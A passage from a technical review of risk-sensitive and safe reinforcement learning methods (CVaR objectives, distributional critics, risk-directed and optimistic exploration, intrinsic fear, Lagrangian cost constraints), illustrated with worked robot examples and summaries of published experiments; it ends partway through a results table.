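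The twenty numbers average 6.5, the correct expected return, and the lowest two average −25, the correct CVaR at 10%. In longer tasks, the agent uses the reward plus the discounted quantiles of the next state instead of waiting for the full return, just as Q-learning uses the next state's value.

A limited number of quantiles can hide rare catastrophes. On route D, only 0.1% of trips end in a fall, but the lowest quantile is at the 2.5% level. All twenty quantiles therefore settle at 10, and would do so even if a fall lost a million points. The agent would need more than 500 evenly spaced quantiles for even one to reflect the fall. More training doesn't fix this, so a designer who cares about accidents this rare can't rely on the standard version of the method.

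Moghimi and Ku, citing Lim and Malik (2022), explain that calculating CVaR from the learned quantiles in each state and picking the action with the highest value generally optimises neither static nor dynamic CVaR. In the earlier example with the broken lift, a robot that recalculates CVaR at the lift takes route B, which departs from the best static plan. It also does not consistently follow the dynamic objective, because its quantiles describe ordinary returns, whereas dynamic CVaR requires returns to which the risk measure has already been applied at each later step.

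Moghimi and Ku instead optimise static *spectral risk measures*, which are weighted averages of all the quantiles in which lower quantiles never have less weight than higher ones. CVaR is the special case that gives equal weight to the worst fraction α and none to the rest. Their algorithm alternates between two steps:

1. It uses the current return distribution at the start of the episode to construct a function h that converts each possible total return into a score. For CVaR, h penalises any shortfall below a target.
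2. It holds h fixed and learns the policy with the highest average score. The state now includes the rewards collected so far and the discount that applies to future rewards, so the agent can tell how an action will affect its total return.

The learned distribution then provides a new h, and the cycle repeats. Moghimi and Ku prove that the objective never gets worse from one cycle to the next, although the final policy is not guaranteed to be the best possible. They report that the method outperforms risk-neutral and other risk-sensitive distributional methods. This comparison is between learned policies, so it is little evidence of how many accidents happen during training.

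### Policy gradients and blindness to success

A *policy gradient* method adjusts the policy's parameters directly. The agent runs a batch of episodes, estimates how a small change in each parameter would affect the objective, and moves the parameters in the direction that improves it. For CVaR, this estimate follows from the formula in the previous section, with q now standing for the target that the formula called η. Since q is already at its best value, a small change in it has no first-order effect, and only the average shortfall needs differentiating:

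gradient of CVaR = −(1/α) · E[ max(q − R, 0) · Σ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability the policy gives to the action taken at step t, and ∇ log π is the direction in parameter space that makes that action more likely. The update makes the actions in each episode that falls short of q less likely, in proportion to the shortfall, and episodes above q do not affect it.

Suppose a robot picks each route half the time and runs 400 trips, with CVaR at 5% as its objective. It takes route A about 200 times and falls ten times. The worst 5% of the batch is 20 trips, made up of the ten falls and ten trips on route B, and q is 6. Each fall has a return 66 below q, and no other trip has a return below q. The update therefore depends only on those ten episodes, and it makes route A less likely. Because so few episodes count, the estimate varies a lot from one batch to the next.

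Sometimes a batch produces no update. Suppose the floor is wetter, so that the robot falls on 10% of its trips on route A, and it currently takes that route 90% of the time. A batch of 400 trips then contains 36 falls and 40 safe trips on route B. The worst 20 trips are all falls with a return of −60, so q is −60, no trip has a return below q, and the gradient is zero. The robot has 40 examples of how to avoid falling but learns nothing from them because they aren't among the worst 20.

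In *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures*, Moghimi and Ku (2025) call this kind of problem "blindness to success", which they attribute to Greenberg and colleagues (2022). They describe it as a flaw in the objective itself, since CVaR depends only on the worst returns. Routes B and C, for example, both have a CVaR of 6 at α = 0.1, although C never returns less than B and sometimes returns 100 more.

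One remedy that the spectral family allows is to mix the mean back in:

ω · E[R] + (1 − ω) · CVaR(R)

With ω = 0.5, route C scores 11 and route B scores 6. The mean also restores a gradient on the wet floor, where route A returns 3 on average and route B returns 6. This gradient favours the safe route even while the CVaR term provides none.

That worked because A had become bad on average too. If the robot fell on 5.5% of its trips and nearly always took route A, the CVaR gradient at 5% would again be close to zero in a large batch, but the mean return of A would be 6.15, so the mean would reinforce taking the dangerous route. A larger α avoids this problem. At α = 0.2 on the 10% floor, the worst 80 trips include successes as well as falls, q rises to 10, and the falls count against route A again. A designer could start with a large α and reduce it as falls become rarer, although the robot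 would be less cautious at the beginning, when it knows least.

### Actor-critics for static and dynamic risk

An *actor-critic* method trains a policy, called the actor, and a value estimator, called the critic, which is used to evaluate the actor's choices. Moghimi and Ku use a critic that learns quantiles and an actor that maximises the average of the function h, and they update h as the return distribution changes. Their framework works with both random and deterministic policies. It can also learn *offline*, from a fixed set of recorded experience, without acting in the environment.

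Offline learning is attractive for safety because the agent causes no accidents during training. But someone still has to collect the data, and an offline agent learns as little about the danger from twenty safe recordings of route A as it would from twenty safe trips. Moghimi and Ku report that their policies outperformed those of other risk-sensitive offline methods across various environments. This comparison measures the final policies, not the harm done in collecting the data.

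Luo and Delage address dynamic risk instead. An exact policy gradient for this objective requires episodes from an altered environment where bad outcomes are more frequent than in the real one, and the algorithm must calculate the right alteration at every step. Luo and Delage skip this calculation. Their actor makes an action more likely if the critic gives it a higher risk-adjusted value than the alternatives in the same state.

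This shortcut provably leads to the optimal policy when there are finitely many states and actions, the critic's values are exact and the learning rate is small enough. An improvement in one state cannot lower the value of an earlier state, because a coherent risk measure never gives a lower score to uniformly better outcomes. The proof also requires the updates to cover every state, including the squares at the edge of a cliff.

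The critic for the expectile uses the rescaled TD errors described above. No single error function of this kind has CVaR as its minimum, so the CVaR critic has to learn two numbers. One is the quantile q at level α, which it adjusts quickly. The other is CVaR itself, which it moves slowly towards

q − (1/α) · max(q − target, 0)

where the target is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. On route A with α = 0.1, q settles at 10. A successful trip then suggests a CVaR of 10, and a fall suggests 10 − 70/0.1 = −690. The average is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 690 = −25, which is correct, but a learner that sees an occasional −690 among many 10s will have noisy estimates.

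Luo and Delage tested both versions in four environments. In their cliff world, the agent loses 1 point for each safe step and 100 for going over the edge. A sideways step along the edge has a 20% chance of slipping over it, and in part of the next row, a sideways step has a 10% chance of slipping towards the edge. The route with the best average score uses that next row, while a longer route avoids the danger. Both versions learned the longer route, and did so faster than an earlier expectile method. In a maze, they also learned to avoid a square with a highly variable reward.

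The results were less consistent in two control tasks that used neural networks. In a simulated moon landing, Luo and Delage added random rewards whenever the craft was in the right half of the screen. The expectile version spent more time in the left half than a risk-neutral learner and scored higher on average over its three worst landings out of fifteen. The CVaR version also favoured the left half but performed slightly worse overall and was harder to tune. In the other task, balancing a pole, both versions spent more time in the region without random rewards.

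Performance in the control tasks got worse when α was very small. Luo and Delage suggest that strong risk aversion may discourage exploration while the agent is still uncertain about its environment. This would make these methods hard to use where caution matters most, because a small α is needed to emphasize rare disasters.

The risk that Luo and Delage added is a fall in the cliff world, but in the other three environments it is a noisy reward, which does no lasting damage. The main results come from evaluation episodes run at intervals during training and do not measure how often the agents went over the cliff while learning.

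### Staying in a safe set

The methods so far all measure danger by its effect on the return. In *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control*, Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026) instead start from a set of safe states and divide the agent into two controllers. The regular controller is meant to complete the task at the lowest average cost per step, while the emergency controller is meant to keep the agent inside the safe set even if the regular controller makes the worst possible choice.

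To turn this into a risk-sensitive problem, let dₜ be the probability that the state after step t is safe, and let cₜ = log dₜ. The probability of staying safe for n steps is then

P(safe for n steps) = E[ exp(c₀ + c₁ + … + cₙ₋₁) ]

This average is over an altered process in which unsafe moves never happen and the probabilities of the remaining moves are scaled up to sum to 1. If every step carries a 5% risk, each c is log 0.95 ≈ −0.051, and the probability of surviving twenty steps is exp(−1.03) ≈ 0.36, the same as before. The right-hand side has the form of exponential utility, so known methods for that measure apply. The emergency controller maximises the long-run average of the logarithm, which is −0.051 per step in this example and 0 for an agent that never leaves the safe set.

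The agent can learn without being given the probabilities dₜ. After a step to a safe state, the emergency controller's estimate moves towards the value of that state, divided by a reference value that keeps the numbers on a fixed scale. After a step to an unsafe state, the estimate moves towards zero, so the designer doesn't have to choose a penalty for accidents. The regular controller learns more slowly, on a second timescale, so that it can treat the emergency controller's estimates as nearly constant.

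Lin and colleagues prove that the emergency estimates converge to the right values. If some emergency policy can always keep the agent safe, whatever the regular controller does, then an agent following the policy it learns in the limit will never leave the safe set. They state that this guarantee does not cover exploration during training or a policy learned from a limited amount of training. The proof also requires the agent to keep trying every combination of actions, including dangerous ones, in every safe state.

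Lin and colleagues' first test is a 5 × 5 grid world with three unsafe cells between the start and the goal. At each step the agent picks a direction and one of two modes. Normal mode moves it in the intended direction 70% of the time but can carry it into an unsafe cell. Shield mode moves it as intended only 60% of the time but blocks any move into an unsafe cell. The second test adapts CarGoal, a driving task from the Safety Gymnasium simulator in which a vehicle must get past a barrier of eight hazards. The adapted version has 169 safe states and one unsafe state, again with a shield.

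Over 100 training runs in each environment, the new algorithm's final policies had a violation probability of exactly zero and often reached the goal. Two comparison methods, which use an adjustable penalty to trade off reward and safety, reached the goal less often and had high violation probabilities. All the methods had access to the shield, so the comparison shows that the new algorithm learned to use it more reliably. It doesn't show that the algorithm can find a safe policy without a shield. A fixed rule to use Shield mode at every step would also have produced zero violations. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't cover the CarGoal test, because the agent cannot get from every safe state to every other.

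The figure of zero comes from evaluations with exploration switched off. During training, the emergency controller chose its mode at random on 10% of steps, so even a controller that had learned to prefer the shield would have gone without it on 5% of steps. In the grid world, that is about 7,500 of the 150,000 training steps. Whenever the agent entered an unsafe cell, the simulation put it back in a safe one and training continued. Lin and colleagues do not report how often this happened.

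## Using risk estimates to choose exploratory actions

An agent that has learned which actions are dangerous can still have accidents if it explores at random. The emergency controller in Lin and colleagues' tests, for example, explored at random on a tenth of its steps. A risk estimate can guide exploration without changing the reward or the objective, so the agent can still learn the true average value of each action.

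### A safety score inside the softmax

A step can have a high long-term value and still carry an immediate chance of death. Law (2005), in *Risk-Directed Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, argued that an agent should keep track of both, and gave each action a separate risk score:

Risk(s, a) = λ · H(s, a) − (1 − λ) · r̄(s, a) / max |r̄(s, ·)|

H is the entropy of the outcome, which measures how unpredictable the next state is and equals zero if the action always leads to the same place. The expected immediate reward is r̄, and the formula divides it by the largest expected reward, ignoring signs, among the actions available in that state. The designer sets λ between 0 and 1. The agent then mixes a safety score, 1 − Risk, with the ordinary value:

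U(s, a) = p · (1 − Risk(s, a)) + (1 − p) · Q(s, a)

The agent picks actions by softmax, using U in place of Q. With p = 0 this is ordinary softmax exploration, and with p = 1 it considers only immediate risk.

Suppose a fall gives a reward of −1, the dock gives +1 and every other step gives 0, as in Law's experiments. A step along the stairwell edge has a value of 0.8 and a 5% chance of a fall, while a step along the wall has a value of 0.7 and a certain outcome. With λ = 0.5, the entropy of the edge step (about 0.20) contributes 0.10 to its risk. Its expected reward of −0.05 becomes −1 after the division and contributes another 0.50, for a total risk of 0.60. The wall step has a risk of zero. With p = 0.6, the edge step scores 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.56 and the wall step scores 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.88. At Law's temperature of 0.05, adding risk to the score lowers the chance that the robot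 steps along the edge from 88% to about 0.2%, but the robot's stored value for that step is still 0.8.

The division makes the score crude. If the only alternative were harmless, the edge step would have a risk of 0.50 whether it ended in a fall once in a thousand times or every time. Mixing in the safety score also shrinks the differences between values. If both steps were equally safe, the robot would choose the better one 69% of the time instead of 88%. Law acknowledges that the rule can select bad actions too often.

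Law tested the method in two 20 × 20 cliff worlds, one with the cliff close to the agent's route and one with it further away. The agent moved as intended 80% of the time and otherwise slipped into a neighbouring cell. Law averaged the results over 20 runs of 100 episodes each. When the agent had the true probabilities and rewards from the start, intermediate values of p gave the best scores, beginning with the earliest episodes. With p = 1, the agent avoided risk at each step but had no reason to finish, so it wandered for tens of thousands of steps per episode, and about 70% of its episodes still ended in a fall.

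The agent did worse when it had to learn the probabilities itself, and needed about twice as many episodes to reach the same training score. With p = 0.6, it still generally outperformed plain softmax and two methods that favour actions the agent has tried rarely or not recently. Law attributes the improvement partly to a significantly lower percentage of falls during learning. However, when the agent used Sarsa, a variant of Q-learning, and learned its model in the world with the nearby cliff, its final policy could be worse than plain softmax's. This exception is serious because a real robot is likely to face nearby danger without a reliable model.

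### Controllability from temporal-difference errors

A simpler risk estimate needs no model of the environment. Gehring and Precup (2013), in *Smart Exploration in Reinforcement Learning using Absolute Temporal Difference Errors*, call an action *controllable* if its TD errors are usually small, because the agent can then predict what will happen. The agent keeps a running estimate C for each action and updates it after every TD error δ:

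C(s, a) ← C(s, a) − α′( |δ| + C(s, a) )

Here α′ is a learning rate, and C settles at the negative of the average absolute TD error. The agent chooses the action with the highest Q(s, a) + ωC(s, a), where ω is the weight on controllability.

Route A from the earlier example returns 10 on 95% of trips and −60 on the rest. Once its value has settled at 6.5, a success produces a TD error of 3.5 and a fall produces an error of −66.5. The average absolute error is 0.95 × 3.5 + 0.05 × 66.5 = 6.65, so C is −6.65. Route B always returns 6 and has a C of zero. With ω = 0.5, route A scores about 3.2 and route B scores 6, so the robot takes B. The robot's stored value for A remains 6.5, whereas Mihatsch and Neuneier's rescaled errors reduced it to 0.45.

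Because controllability uses the size of the error and ignores its sign, better-than-expected outcomes also count against an action. Route C, which is route B with an occasional bonus of 100, has an average return of 16 and a controllability of −18. With ω = 1 it scores −2, so the robot wrongly prefers B, as it did with mean minus variance. *Learning to Explore in Diverse Reward Settings via Temporal-Difference-Error Maximization* (2025) instead rewards large TD errors.

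Gehring and Precup first tested controllability in an 18 × 18 grid with several "slippery" patches. An ordinary step gave a reward of −1, while a step out of a slippery cell gave a random reward between −12 and 10 that also averaged −1. Over 10,000 runs of 2,400 episodes, the agent with the controllability bonus learned faster than ordinary Sarsa, and its returns varied less. Intermediate values of ω gave the most stable results. Nothing in this grid did lasting harm, so the results are better evidence about handling noise than about avoiding danger.

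Their helicopter experiment is closer to a safety test. A simulated helicopter had to hover in random winds, choosing from 256 combinations of rotor settings, and an episode ended early if the helicopter crashed or drifted away. Gehring and Precup tuned the learning rate for the baseline, which didn't use controllability, and kept the same rate for the other versions, which if anything favoured the baseline. Over 50 runs, both versions with controllability stayed in the air significantly longer than the baseline during learning. A very high weight on controllability, ω = 50, drastically improved early performance, but the behaviour became too cautious and the final policy was suboptimal. Flight time is only an indirect measure of harm, because it doesn't separate crashes from drifting away.

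Whether these methods preserve the true values depends on the learning algorithm. Unlike Q-learning, Sarsa updates each estimate with the value of the action the agent takes next, so a cautious Sarsa agent learns the average return of its own cautious behaviour, which may differ from the best policy's return. Q-learning can recover the best policy's values if the agent still tries every action often enough.

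### The first steps are unprotected

Neither method can protect the robot before it has learned the risk. If the robot has taken ten steps along the stairwell without falling, its learned model contains no falls, and Law's formula assigns the edge no more risk than the wall. Controllability can be even less helpful. If its estimates start at zero, an untried step into the stairwell gets the best possible score, higher than any step that has already produced a TD error.

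Dangers are easier to avoid when there are warning signs. A helicopter may become unstable, causing large TD errors, well before it crashes, whereas walking on a dry floor provides no warning of the drop beside it. This early warning may explain why controllability helped in the helicopter task.

A designer can also supply the risk estimate in advance. In the softmax example, if the robot is given the 5% risk but its value estimates for both steps are zero, then from its first choice it chooses the edge less than once in a thousand times. But a designer who knew every probability and reward could calculate a good policy without any trials. The method seems most useful when the designer knows roughly where the hazards are but not the best route between them.

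### Too cautious to find the safe route

A risk-averse agent can also fail by exploring too little, as Luo and Delage suspected after their control tasks. Law describes a world in which a cliff separates the agent from its food. An agent that always prefers the safer region never crosses and eventually runs out of resources. Law compares this with an experiment in which yellow-eyed juncos could choose between three seeds for certain and an even chance of six or none. The birds preferred the certain seeds at 19°C but the gamble at 1°C, when three seeds did not replace the energy the birds used.

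Too little data can make a robot overly cautious. Suppose the robot tries route D, on which it falls once in a thousand trips on average, and it falls during its first five trips. It then estimates D's CVaR at 10% as −60 and switches to route B, which scores 6. It never collects the data it would need to learn that D's true CVaR is 9.3.

### Optimism about the return distribution

Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues (2019), in *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative*, address this problem by making the estimated distribution of returns temporarily better than the data suggest. Let F(x) be the estimated probability of a return of x or less, and n the number of times the agent has tried the action. For every x below the highest possible return, the algorithm replaces F(x) with

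max( F(x) − c/√n, 0 )

The method moves a share c/√n of the probability from the worst returns to the highest possible return. The agent then calculates each action's CVaR from the altered distribution and picks the action with the highest CVaR. The constant c sets the amount of optimism, which decreases as n grows.

With c = 0.5, the algorithm removes the lowest 22% of the probability from route D's distribution. The early fall was one of five trips, or 20%, so it is removed entirely. This optimism is useful here because the fall was bad luck. The estimated CVaR rises from −60 to 10, and the robot tries D again.

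The same correction does harm on route A. After twenty trips and one fall, the correction raises the estimated CVaR from −25 to 10, so the robot keeps taking A. If the robot keeps falling at the average rate, it won't switch to B until it has made about 128 trips and fallen about six times. A robot that used the uncorrected estimate would usually have switched after the first fall.

Keramati and colleagues prove that, for a fixed policy and finitely many states and actions, a large enough c makes the estimates optimistic with high probability, but they do not prove that the full algorithm finds the best policy. They tested the algorithm with CVaR at 25% in three simulated tasks: deciding when to replace a machine, choosing HIV drugs and dosing insulin for type 1 diabetes. In the first two tasks, the algorithm learned good policies much faster than epsilon-greedy exploration. For diabetes,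 they tuned both algorithms on one simulated patient and tested them on three others, where their algorithm matched or improved on epsilon-greedy.

Optimism can instead take the form of a bonus based on the upper part of the distribution. Mavrin, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration*, choose the action with the highest

Q(s, a) + cₜ · √σ₊²

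where σ₊² measures the spread of returns after discarding the lower tail. A bonus for ordinary variance would attract the robot to route A because of its falls. The truncated version gives A no bonus, since all its better outcomes are equal, but gives one to route C for its lucky finds. The multiplier cₜ shrinks over time because inherent randomness would otherwise keep attracting the agent long after it had learned everything it could. In a simple choice between several random rewards, this decaying bonus significantly outperformed a constant one. *Variance Control for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2023) later reported more efficient exploration in Atari games with a better estimate of the variance.

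This rule speeds up learning without making the agent risk-averse. As Keramati and colleagues point out, the learning objective is still the expected return, so the robot in the example would settle on route A for its higher average return, despite the falls.

### Optimism with a limit on bad outcomes

McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025) combine optimism with a constrained objective in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm, ORAC, is designed to maximize return while keeping the CVaR of the cost (here, the average of the highest costs) below a limit. It extends WCSAC, an existing actor-critic algorithm, with a second policy used only to collect experience.

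ORAC's exploration policy treats model uncertainty and inherent randomness differently. Several critics independently estimate the cost, and each learns quantiles that represent inherent randomness. Where their estimates differ, the agent probably lacks data, so ORAC uses a cost below their average. It also uses a reward estimate above the average of its two reward critics. Suppose two critics estimate the worst-case cost of a little-known route at 4 and 8. Their average is 6 and their standard deviation is 2. With the optimism weight of 2 that McCarthy and colleagues used in their maze, the estimate becomes 6 − 2 × 2 = 2. If the limit is 5, the agent now has reason to try the route. If both critics estimate a familiar route at 20, the estimate stays at 20 because the standard deviation is zero.

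ORAC then shifts its exploratory actions towards higher optimistic reward and lower optimistic cost. It increases the weight on cost when the cost estimate is above the limit and reduces it when the estimate is below. The shift shrinks to zero over training.

The clearest results come from a maze with two routes to the goal. The short route costs 2 units, or 20 if a guard is present, while the long route always costs 4. The agent's average cost over the worst 5% of episodes must not exceed 5. With a 15% chance of a guard, the short route costs 4.7 on average, so a risk-neutral agent can take it, but a risk-averse agent should take the long one. WCSAC found the long route in six runs out of ten and ORAC in all ten. When the guard appeared only 10% of the time, WCSAC succeeded in three runs and ORAC in eight. WCSAC sometimes got stuck and took neither route. McCarthy and colleagues helped both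 algorithms by adding a small reward in one corner to encourage them to explore the long route.

The improvement was smaller in two navigation tasks from Safety Gymnasium, where the cost limit was 10. In the harder task, which required the agent to press the right button while avoiding obstacles, ORAC reduced the average cost of the worst half of episodes from 11.9 to 9.6 but earned slightly less reward. When the requirement was tightened to cover the worst quarter of episodes, both algorithms exceeded the limit, ORAC by more. ORAC was also sensitive to its optimism weights. Of the five combinations tested in the button task, only the one used in the main experiments met the limit. A designer might need many unsafe training runs to find such a combination.

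In a third test, the agent controlled the temperature and energy use of a building during occasional power cuts. Both ORAC and WCSAC kept costs within the limit, but ORAC earned more reward and reduced the share of time outside the comfort range during power cuts from 70% to 65%.

### Does optimism cause more accidents?

Optimism makes the agent retry actions that have already gone badly, but it may also help the agent find a good policy sooner and so spend less time behaving dangerously. The second effect seems to have been stronger in the diabetes simulations, where Keramati and colleagues measured the percentage of training episodes in which a patient had dangerously low or high blood sugar. For the three test patients, the percentages were 11.2%, 2.3% and 3.3% with epsilon-greedy exploration, and 4.2%, 1.4% and 1.7% with optimism.

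Epsilon-greedy is a weak baseline for safety because it gives some insulin doses at random. The results show that directed optimism can be safer than random exploration, but Keramati and colleagues did not compare their algorithm with one designed to prevent harm during learning. They describe their algorithm as suitable when bad outcomes are undesirable but not catastrophic.

McCarthy and colleagues do not report a comparable count of harm from exploration. They measured costs in separate evaluation runs during training and found that ORAC's policy had lower costs than WCSAC's early in training on one navigation task. Those runs measured the learned policy's safety, not the harm done while collecting training data. They state that ORAC does not guarantee safe exploration.

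Researchers also disagree about when an agent should be most cautious. *Risk Perspective Exploration in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proposes starting with a preference for risk and gradually moving to the desired level of caution. According to Law, Mihatsch and Neuneier similarly suggest keeping κ small until learning has converged and then increasing it. Geibel's method instead starts by looking for a policy with as little risk as possible, then gives the return more influence until the number of safe states starts to fall. For a robot that cannot survive a fall, Geibel's order seems better, because the other two allow the most risk when the agent knows least. However, Geibel's agent still has to enter some fatal states before it can estimate how likely they are.

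## Adding penalties for danger to the reward

Unlike the methods in the previous section, a safety penalty changes the reward. The agent learns from r − λc, where c measures danger and λ is the weight of the penalty. Any standard algorithm can learn from the new reward, so penalties are easy to add, but λ is hard to choose.

### How large a fixed penalty must be

Suppose a delivery robot gains 1 point per episode by taking corners fast, but crashes in one episode out of 1,000 as a result. If the penalty for a crash is below 1,000 points, the robot still earns more reward on average by taking corners fast. The designer can't calculate this threshold in advance without knowing the crash rate, which is one of the things the robot has to learn.

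With a penalty of 2,000, the habit loses 1 point per episode on average, but the robot gains a point in 999 episodes out of 1,000. The penalty per episode has a standard deviation of 2,000 × √(0.001 × 0.999) ≈ 63, so the average over n episodes has a standard error of about 63/√n. The robot needs about 16,000 episodes before the average loss of 1 point is twice the standard error, and it will crash about 16 times in those episodes.

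A larger penalty helps only up to a point. At 10,000, the average loss is 9 points per episode and the standard deviation is 316, so the robot needs about 4,900 episodes and five crashes. Raising the penalty further can't bring this below about 4,000 episodes and four crashes, because the standard deviation grows along with the average loss.

In *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016) argued that a penalty large enough to discourage rare accidents makes the variance of the return very large. In their example, a car's return is between −1 and 1 on a trip without an accident and −r on a trip with one. If accidents have probability p, they reduce the expected return by pr, so r has to be much larger than 1/p to discourage reckless driving. The variance of the return then grows as pr². If the designer wants at most one accident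 in a billion trips and sets r to ten billion, the standard deviation of the return is over 300,000, while the returns of accident-free trips differ by at most 2. The learner would also need a billion trips, on average, to experience one accident.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concluded that hard safety constraints belong outside the learning process. In their design, the learned part of the system chooses the car's target speed, its position in the lane and whether to give way to each nearby vehicle. A fixed planner turns these choices into a path that must stay on the road and not come too close to the predicted path of another vehicle. Safety therefore depends on how good these predictions are. The evidence for the design is thin, because they tried it on a merging manoeuvre with proprietary software and called the result a demonstration, not a reproducible experiment.

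Their argument applies most strongly when the accident is the only signal of danger. A driving agent can also learn from near misses and other warning signs, which are far more common. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026), which uses vision-language models to train a driving agent, combines a large collision penalty with a shaping reward at every step without a collision. The agent learned safe policies even when the collision penalty was zero. But in that test it received no reward after a collision, so it still lost whatever it would have earned afterwards.

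### How a neural network forgets danger

A penalty of the right size can still stop working during training. If the estimates are stored in a table and a fall lowers the value of a step to −50, the value stays at −50 until the robot tries that step again. Large tasks have too many states for a table, so a *deep Q-network* (DQN) estimates Q with a neural network. Each update changes weights that many states share, so it can alter the estimates for states the agent hasn't visited in a long time.

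A DQN typically trains on random batches from a *replay buffer*, a store of recent experience. A buffer of 100,000 steps contains no falls once the robot has walked safely for longer than that. If the buffer kept every step, the falls would stay in it but would be sampled less often as safe steps accumulated. With ten falls in a million steps, a batch of 32 would include a fall about once in 3,100 updates.

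Researchers call this loss of old knowledge *catastrophic forgetting*. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) describes a cycle in which the agent learns to avoid a disaster, forgets it, drifts back towards it and has to experience it again. A larger penalty doesn't prevent this, because the penalty disappears from the training data along with the accident.

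### Intrinsic fear

Their remedy, called *intrinsic fear*, stores the evidence of danger separately and uses it to train a second network:

1. When an episode ends in a catastrophe, the algorithm puts the last k states before it in a danger buffer and the earlier states in a safe buffer. The number k is the *fear radius*.
2. A classifier F learns to tell the two kinds of state apart, using batches drawn half from each buffer. Its output is between 0 for safe and 1 for imminent catastrophe.
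3. The Q-learning target becomes r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − λ · F(s′), where λ is the *fear factor*.

In the Q-learning example from the first section, the target was −1 + 0.9 × 8 = 6.2. If the classifier gives the next square a score of 0.3 and λ is 40, the target falls to 6.2 − 12 = −5.8. This lower target favors turning back several steps before the edge. Catastrophes are rare enough for the danger buffer to keep every example, so the classifier continues to train on them long after the agent stops having accidents.

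Because half of each batch comes from the danger buffer, the classifier's output greatly overstates the probability of a catastrophe, though it still ranks states by danger. Suppose 1% of all states come shortly before a catastrophe. A state with exactly that average level of danger is equally common in both halves of the batch, so the classifier scores it at 0.5 instead of 0.01. A designer therefore cannot interpret λ as the penalty for an actual catastrophe.

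Lipton and colleagues prove a limit on how much the fear term can reduce reward. If rewards are between 0 and 1 per step and the best policy for the original task is in danger states at most a fraction ε of the time, then the best policy under the modified reward loses at most λε in average reward. This is because fear penalties lower the original best policy's average reward by at most λε, and the new best policy must score at least as well after its own penalties. Removing those penalties can only raise its score. With λ = 40 and ε = 0.001, the loss is at most 0.04 per step.

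The guarantee therefore depends on the best policy staying away from danger. With λ = 40, the bound is uninformative once ε reaches 2.5%, because it then allows a loss as large as the maximum reward. One of the paper's own examples is a robot barber that gets more reward for a closer shave but causes disaster if it goes slightly closer than the best one. The ideal barber would work in the danger zone most of the time, so the bound would allow a large loss. A second theorem shows that errors in the classifier matter less as the classifier gets more data, but the proof has a constant of 3,200, so the theorem guarantees little without a great deal of data. Neither theorem limits the number of catastrophes.

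### What the fear experiments found

Lipton and colleagues designed a game called Adventure Seeker to expose the forgetting problem. A player on a hill moves left or right by 0.01 per turn, with random noise of about the same size, and earns more the higher it stands. The player dies if it goes past either end. The solution is to move right when below some threshold and left when above it. An ordinary DQN soon learned a good policy, but with further training it began always moving right and died. With a fear radius of 5 and a fear factor of 40, every agent stopped dying within 14 runs.

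In Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, some agents with a short fear radius survived for millions of steps, while others kept dropping the pole. In the bad runs, the classifier reacted only in the last five moves before a failure, when it was too late to recover. In the better runs, the classifier often gave scores between 0.1 and 0.5, which distinguished mild danger from certain failure. Lipton and colleagues settled on a radius of 20, and the agents with the fear penalty far outperformed ordinary DQNs.

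They also tried a simpler remedy for forgetting, training a DQN more often on its stored catastrophes, but it did no better than the ordinary DQN. The extra training should have helped if forgetting the final accident were the whole problem, so the early warning is probably an important part of why intrinsic fear works.

Results were mixed in three Atari games, where every lost life counted as a catastrophe. With a fear radius of 5 and a fear factor of 0.5, the agent with fear scored higher than the ordinary DQN in all three. In Asteroids it also lost fewer lives. In Freeway it learned quickly, while the ordinary DQN never scored within the time allowed. In Seaquest, reward rose but the catastrophe rate hardly changed. Lipton and colleagues suggest that the agent may have learned to trade lives for extra points. This is the sizing problem again, since a large enough reward can outweigh the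 penalty from any fixed fear factor. Penalties can also create perverse incentives.

Intrinsic fear requires little prior knowledge, because someone only has to recognise a catastrophe after it happens. But the danger buffer starts empty, so intrinsic fear, like the risk estimates in the previous section, cannot protect the agent from its first accidents. A designer could start the buffer with recordings from a simulator or other robots, as long as the dangers are similar.

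### A penalty weight that adjusts itself

Instead of guessing λ, a designer can state how much harm is acceptable and let the algorithm find the weight. This turns the constrained objective into

minimise over λ ≥ 0, maximise over policies: E[return] − λ · (E[cost] − d)

The weight λ is then a *Lagrange multiplier*. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, interpret it as the price of breaking the constraint. The algorithm raises the price when the measured cost is above the limit d and lowers it when the cost is below:

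λ ← max( 0, λ + η · (measured cost − d) )

In the first staircase example, suppose a fall counts as a cost of 1 instead of a reward of −100. The short route then returns 11 on a success and −4 after a fall on the fifth step. With a 5% chance of falling, its average return is 10.25, compared with 5 for the detour. The robot chooses the short route until the penalty weight λ reaches 105.

Suppose the limit is one fall per hundred crossings, η = 100, and λ is updated after each batch of a hundred crossings. Each batch on the short route includes about five falls and raises λ by 100 × (0.05 − 0.01) = 4. With λ starting at zero, the robot takes the short route for 27 batches and falls about 135 times, though the limit allows only 27 falls in that many crossings. It then switches to the detour, where it never falls, and λ drops by 1 per batch. After about four batches, the short route looks better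 again. In the long run, the robot spends one batch in five on the short route and falls on 1% of its crossings, which matches the limit.

No fixed penalty has this effect, because the robot always takes the short route when the penalty is below 105 and never takes it when the penalty is above 105. Kushwaha and colleagues note that the best policy under constraints may have to choose its actions partly at random. In this example, the robot also uses its whole allowance of falls, because leaving any of it unused would mean collecting less reward.

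Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, built this update into an actor-critic method. At each step the critic learns from r − λc, which lets it use ordinary TD errors. The critic changes fastest, the policy more slowly and λ slowest, so the slower parts stay nearly fixed while the faster ones adjust. They proved that the method converges to a policy within the limit, provided that every policy at a local minimum of the step-by-step penalty satisfies the real constraint. The proof doesn't guarantee that policies stay within the limit during training, or that the final policy is the best one within the limit.

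The method was tested on six simulated robots. Average torque had to stay below 25% to reduce wear on the motors. The table gives average torque followed by reward.

| Robot | No penalty | Fixed weight of 0.1 | Learned weight |
|---|---|---|---|
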